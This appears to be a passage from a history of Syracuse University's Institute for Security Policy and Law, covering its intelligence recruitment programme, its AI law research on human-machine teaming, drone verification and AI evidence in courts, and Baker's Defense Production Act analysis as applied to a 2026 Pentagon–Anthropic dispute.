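Conrad listed ten topics to show how much the institute's work had broadened. INSCT had worked on all ten in 2016–17, and its annual report for that year already used "critical infrastructure", "rule of law" and "veterans affairs" as headings.

| Topic in the 2019 announcement | Example of INSCT's work in 2016–17 |
|---|---|
| Homeland security | Classroom exercise about a drone attack on the state fairgrounds |
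| Law of armed conflict | Workshop on when a state may use force against terrorists |
| Violent extremism | Student research on prevention programmes |
| Postconflict reconstruction | Lecture on corruption in Afghanistan by the US inspector general for reconstruction |
| Disaster response | Conference talks on the military's role in domestic crises |
| Rule of law | Panel on the day after the 2016 presidential election |
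| Veterans' affairs | Grant to study military service and citizenship |
| Critical infrastructure | Study of privacy risks in local electricity markets |
| Cybersecurity | Talks and articles on cyber espionage and surveillance |
| Emerging technologies | Project on drone law |

Some of these examples are weak evidence, since a panel or a lecture is not a research programme. Still, INSCT was already working on nine of the ten topics before its name changed. On the tenth, emerging technologies, it had studied drones and cyber operations under Banks, but its 2017 report lists no project on AI.

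Baker brought AI to INSCT before it was renamed. The Conference Board's *Hon. James E. Baker*, a biography from his time as INSCT's director, lists emerging technologies and national security among the classes he taught. While director, he also discussed AI and the law of war on a podcast, Business Law Today's *Robot Rules*. The conversation covered international rules for autonomous weapons, the strengths and weaknesses of AI in military work, and Baker's worry that AI would worsen existing faults in how governments make security decisions.

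INSCT had helped students get security jobs in the private sector before it offered a course on the legal practice behind them. By 2017 one recent law graduate with an INSCT certificate was handling national security and government contracting matters at Arnold & Porter, the firm where Jeffress was a partner. Other graduates had gone to consultancies, a cybersecurity company and Airbus.

Diversity in the intelligence workforce was the newest of Boise's three areas. It was not on Conrad's list of ten, but the law school added it to a later version. INSCT had long trained people for intelligence careers, and Murrett taught a class on the intelligence agencies, but the 2017 report describes no programme to make the agencies' recruits more diverse. That work began with the ICCAE award of June 2019, five months before the new name was announced. Emerging technologies also had outside funding,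 from CSET, so Baker had found sponsors for two of the three areas by the time the name changed.

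## What the institute has done under its new name, 2019–2026

The larger of the two awards, up to $1.5 million over five years, came from the US intelligence agencies. In June 2019 they named Syracuse one of eight Intelligence Community Centers for Academic Excellence (ICCAE), universities they fund to prepare students for intelligence careers. The other award, $500,000 from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), paid for SPL's research on AI.

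### Recruits for the intelligence agencies

Congress created the ICCAE programme in 2005 to make the intelligence workforce more ethnically and culturally diverse. Syracuse University planned to recruit women, veterans, students with disabilities and members of minorities, and to offer them intelligence courses, language teaching and study abroad (Syracuse University, 2019). Murrett led the project, with Baker as co-leader. Murrett wanted a workforce that represented the whole country, and the plan was also based on the assumption that people with varied experience make better analysts.

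Conrad listed four partners: Wells College in upstate New York; Norfolk State University, a historically Black university in Virginia; and two parts of the City University of New York, John Jay College of Criminal Justice and City College's Grove School of Engineering.

The programme's results are harder to find than its plans. It held a day-long symposium in March 2020, and the next year it gave scholarships to 13 students, as Haley reported in *Syracuse University Intelligence Community Center for Academic Excellence Awards Downey Scholarships* (2021). The scholarships honour Jack Downey, an American intelligence officer whom China captured during the Korean War and held long after it. In March 2022 two of the programme's faculty members presented its successes to New York policymakers. The university's description of the talk omits the most important figure for a recruitment programme,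 the number of students who had gone on to work for an intelligence agency (Syracuse University, 2022).

The five years ended in 2024, the year Wells College closed. That December the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which funds the programme, announced six new grants. ODNI (2024) did not name Syracuse, but it covered only new members, so the omission is weak evidence that Syracuse's funding had ended. Syracuse University's *Intelligence Studies Consortium (ISC)* describes a programme with much the same benefits, including the Downey scholarships, under a different name. Most likely the federal award ended on schedule and the university kept the programme going. Students must be US citizens, take six credits of relevant courses and attend two events a year. SPL is now one of several institutes that support it, and the programme's contact works in executive education at the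 Maxwell School.

### The centaur's dilemma

Under the two-year CSET grant, SPL was to help study the legal, policy and security effects of new technology, support academic work in the field, and provide nonpartisan analysis to lawyers and officials. Baker led the research with Laurie Hobart, who teaches at the law school, and Matthew Mittelsteadt, a recent Syracuse graduate whom SPL took on as its AI fellow. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was the friend who had convinced Baker that AI mattered. CSET made Baker a distinguished fellow and published most of the resulting papers.

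In his book *The Centaur's Dilemma*, Baker poses the question behind all of this work. SPL dates the book to December 2020, while Baker's author note in an April 2021 paper gives 2021. It probably came out in December 2020 with a 2021 date on it, which is common for books.

Pentagon officials call a person and a machine working as a team a "centaur", after the creature that is part human and part horse. Baker asks how much of each decision to leave to the machine. Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt explain in *AI for Judges* (2021) that the more control people keep at the moment of use, the less they gain from the machine's speed and its ability to find meaning in data. For example, if hackers attack a power grid with software that changes tactics every second, a defence that needs an official's approval may act too late, but acting without approval may cut off a hospital by mistake.

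In Baker's account, the law has three purposes: to give officials authority and set its limits, to set out a process for decisions, and to protect constitutional values. Congress and the courts cannot keep up with the technology, but they can always specify who must decide, on what information, and who answers for the result. The book also lists questions for lawyers to ask engineers about data, bias and algorithms.

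In *Human-Machine Teaming*, Mittelsteadt concedes that the dilemma has no single answer, which leaves a commander with good questions but no rule to follow. According to the institute's summary, Baker argued in an April 2021 paper on ethics that ethical codes could fill some of the gaps where Congress lacks the will to legislate.

### What the security lawyers heard

SPL and CSET held an online symposium on the subject for practising lawyers on 29 October 2020, with an audience of more than 180. The organisers did not ask the speakers to reach a consensus. The resulting report, SPL's *National Security Law and the Coming AI Revolution*, is a collection of mostly unattributed observations.

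The panel on the law of armed conflict thought the main principles were sound because they govern how armies use force, whatever the weapon. At least one speaker opposed a new treaty on autonomous weapons. The difficulty was in applying the principles. A Pentagon directive had covered such weapons since 2012, but no weapon had completed its review process.

The speakers held that a machine can never bear responsibility, so the commander who authorises its use must answer for unlawful deaths. They doubted that the law requires AI to be explainable. A commander needs to know what a system will do, and a reliable system may meet that need even if nobody can explain how it works. In a city, AI might learn the daily movements of civilians and help a commander choose when to strike as well as where. But if a bridge collapses, what the AI has learned may become useless, and the speakers did not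 trust the systems of 2020 to relearn the scene in time.

Three of the four people on this panel, including the moderator, worked for a navy or a military college, and nobody from a group campaigning for a treaty took part. The panel's confidence in the existing rules is useful to know about, but it does not show what legal experts in general think.

The second panel discussed bias, starting with simple errors. A program trained on images of box trucks on dark roads at night may mistake an air-conditioning unit on a black roof for a truck. Facial recognition can do more social harm, because its error rates differ by race, age and sex, and a false match can lead the police to the wrong person. The speakers wanted agencies to consult affected groups from the start and to measure how often each group gets a bad result, both before and after the system is in use. They thought lawyers on classified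 projects should take extra care over bias, which makes sense because outsiders cannot check those systems.

The advice to lawyers was to get involved while engineers are still designing a system, because by the time an official wants to use it, others have already made the important choices about data and design. Lawyers should also say whether they are stating the law or recommending a policy. If an army voluntarily uses its most precise weapons, campaigners may argue that the law requires them, which gives the army a reason not to set itself high standards.

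Most of the third panel thought law and policy lagged behind the technology. One speaker replied that outsiders underestimate the Pentagon's existing rules, and cited a safety standard that requires the chance of a software failure to be below one in ten million where lives are at stake.

CSET concluded that officials need not choose between security and law, because legal and ethical care makes AI more accurate. That is often true of testing and good data, but it is harder to reconcile with Baker's dilemma, in which human control at the moment of use reduces speed. Two of the speakers, Matheny and CSET fellow Tarun Chhabra, soon took senior technology posts in the Biden White House, where they could apply these ideas.

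### How to inspect a drone

Many governments and campaigners have called for limits on military AI, such as a rule that only a human may decide to fire. In *AI Verification*, Mittelsteadt (2021) asked how anyone could check that countries were following such limits. An inspector cannot see an algorithm from outside, may not understand its code, and will rarely get permission to read all the software in another country's drone.

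His main proposal, published that February, avoids the need to read it all. He treats a drone as a set of subsystems, such as navigation, fuel, communications and weapons. Its owner would open to inspectors only the subsystems that matter to the treaty, which Mittelsteadt calls verification zones. The rest stay secret as quarantine zones, and inspectors assume that AI controls them. To check a rule about firing, the inspector examines the weapons subsystem and traces the source of its commands. If they come from a person through other open zones, the drone complies. If any come from a quarantine zone, the inspector cannot rule out AI control.

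Engineers could make this easier by adding a checkpoint, a short piece of software that every command to the weapons must pass through. It might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block an order to fire. The inspector would then only need to study the checkpoint.

This would show only that a human gave the order. An operator who approved every target the machine suggested, without thought, would still pass the inspection.

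A cruder method is to look for AI chips. Mittelsteadt expected that within about five years most AI systems would run on specialised chips that an inspector could recognise, though he warned that ordinary processors might be enough for small drones. Chipmakers have since built AI circuits into the processors of everyday phones and laptops, so finding such circuits is now weaker evidence of what a machine is for.

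Owners could also change the software after the inspector leaves. Mittelsteadt proposed detecting such changes with a cryptographic hash, a mathematical function that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. The whole Book of Genesis becomes 64 characters, and changing one letter would produce a completely different string. The inspector keeps the string and compares it with a new one at the next visit, and nobody can work backwards from it to the secret code. However, legitimate software updates also change the string, so each would need a new inspection. He also suggested monitoring the faint radiation that computers give off as they run, since a change in the pattern might reveal tampering.

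Mittelsteadt presented these as ideas for engineers to test. He admitted that designers would have to rebuild many current weapons to separate the zones, and that openness could help hackers. Later research on verification has focused more on how states and companies develop advanced AI, and its proposals include inspecting data centres. Those proposals address a different danger, and a drone that carries its software on board would still need something like his checks.

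### AI in the courtroom

*AI for Judges* appeared in December 2021. Baker and his co-authors expected judges to deal with AI in three roles: as gatekeepers who decide what evidence a jury may hear, as guardians of constitutional rights, and as possible users of AI.

They start their advice for judges, the gatekeepers, with the Supreme Court's *Daubert* test for scientific evidence. A judge asks whether anyone has tested the method, whether other experts have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards govern it and how widely scientists accept it. They would apply the test to each algorithm separately, because AI is too varied to accept or reject as a whole. A face-matching program with a low error rate on a national database may do worse on the local population. Some programs also keep learning, so a court may have to re-examine one it has already approved.

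Their best example is software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime. If a judge sends the defendant to prison because of the prediction, prison itself may make a later crime more or less likely, so nobody can find out whether the software was right.

Defendants also have a right to question the witnesses against them, and the authors ask who the witness is when a machine produces the evidence. The witness could be the software or the engineer who wrote it. Companies will resist handing over the code, which is often their most valuable property, though judges can seal records to protect it.

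On constitutional rights, the paper identifies *Carpenter v. United States*, a 2018 case about 127 days of a suspect's phone location records, as the closest precedent. The Supreme Court held that the police needed a warrant, even though the phone company already had the data. AI raises the same privacy concern on a larger scale because it can combine scattered records into a detailed picture of someone's life.

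The guide's description of AI as able to perform single tasks is out of date, but its legal questions have dated less. In February 2023 the Federal Judicial Center, which educates federal judges, published a version by Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, which does not endorse any particular use of AI. Baker and Hobart then wrote the *Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a chapter in the fourth edition of the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), which the centre produced with the National Academies. The law firm Dechert lists AI among the edition's new subjects. SPL's research on AI has thus continued after the CSET grant ended, and it reaches judges through the manual.

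### The Defense Production Act

Baker's other lasting line of research concerns the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the president could direct industry for national defence, and has renewed it more than 50 times. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Baker argued in *From Shortages to Stockpiles* that the government could use the act to help produce a vaccine at scale. In April 2021 he applied it to AI in *A DPA for the 21st Century*.

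| Power | What the government may do | Baker's example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Put its contracts ahead of a company's other orders | Cloud computing in a crisis |
| Allocation | Direct where materials, services and facilities go | Electricity and computing capacity |
| Incentives | Offer loans and guarantee purchases | American production of chipmaking machines that only a Dutch company makes |
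| Surveys | Require companies to provide information | Warning of coming breakthroughs |

The Pentagon uses the priority power about 300,000 times a year. The allocation power is worded extremely broadly, but Baker found almost no use of it since the Korean War, so nobody knows how far it extends. He wanted Congress to settle those doubts before an emergency, by which he meant a sudden breakthrough by a rival such as China. He did not want the government to use the power on AI companies straight away.

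The dispute that came instead was between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted AI contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms, and threatened to invoke the act if it refused.

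The next day Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, published the analysis *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* on the legal website Lawfare. Rozenshtein (2026) took a central point from Baker, that the act is unclear on whether the government can make a company supply something it does not already sell. Federal emergency officials have claimed that it can. Baker had answered that if Congress meant this, the law ought to state it.

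Much therefore depends on what counts as a new product. The government could argue that Claude without the contractual limits is the same model on different terms. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells, and that it offers nobody a version without them. Rozenshtein thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. If the Pentagon wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude without its built-in restrictions, the result would look much more like a new product, and the government's case would be weaker.

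Rozenshtein also used Baker's remark that having a power available can be enough to get results. Baker was writing about vaccine production, where the Biden administration mostly got what it wanted through consultation. Under Hegseth, legal uncertainty about the power became a threat, because a company that cannot predict the outcome in court has a reason to settle. Baker left it to policymakers to decide whether the government should have such a power, so the paper does not take Anthropic's side. But Baker had identified the gap in the law five years earlier, and Congress had since extended the act to September 2026 without closing it.

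### The institute in 2026

SPL remains small. It lists a staff of four: Baker, Murrett, Keli Perrin (managing director) and Danielle Scharf (office coordinator). Mittelsteadt is not listed, and professors from other parts of the university do most of the teaching.

Much of the institute's work dates from the Banks years. It still offers the three certificates, produces the *Journal of National Security Law & Policy* with Georgetown Law, and hosts speakers on the Middle East and on rebuilding countries after war. A student association holds a yearly conference and publishes its own journal on terrorism and security. Under Baker, the institute has added a public lecture series, the Carol Becker Lecture, which began in New York in October 2019 with a conversation between Baker and the journalist George Packer about American leadership.

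Avril Haines, one of the fellows Baker appointed in 2019, became director of national intelligence in January 2021. This put her in charge of the office that was paying for ICCAE at Syracuse.
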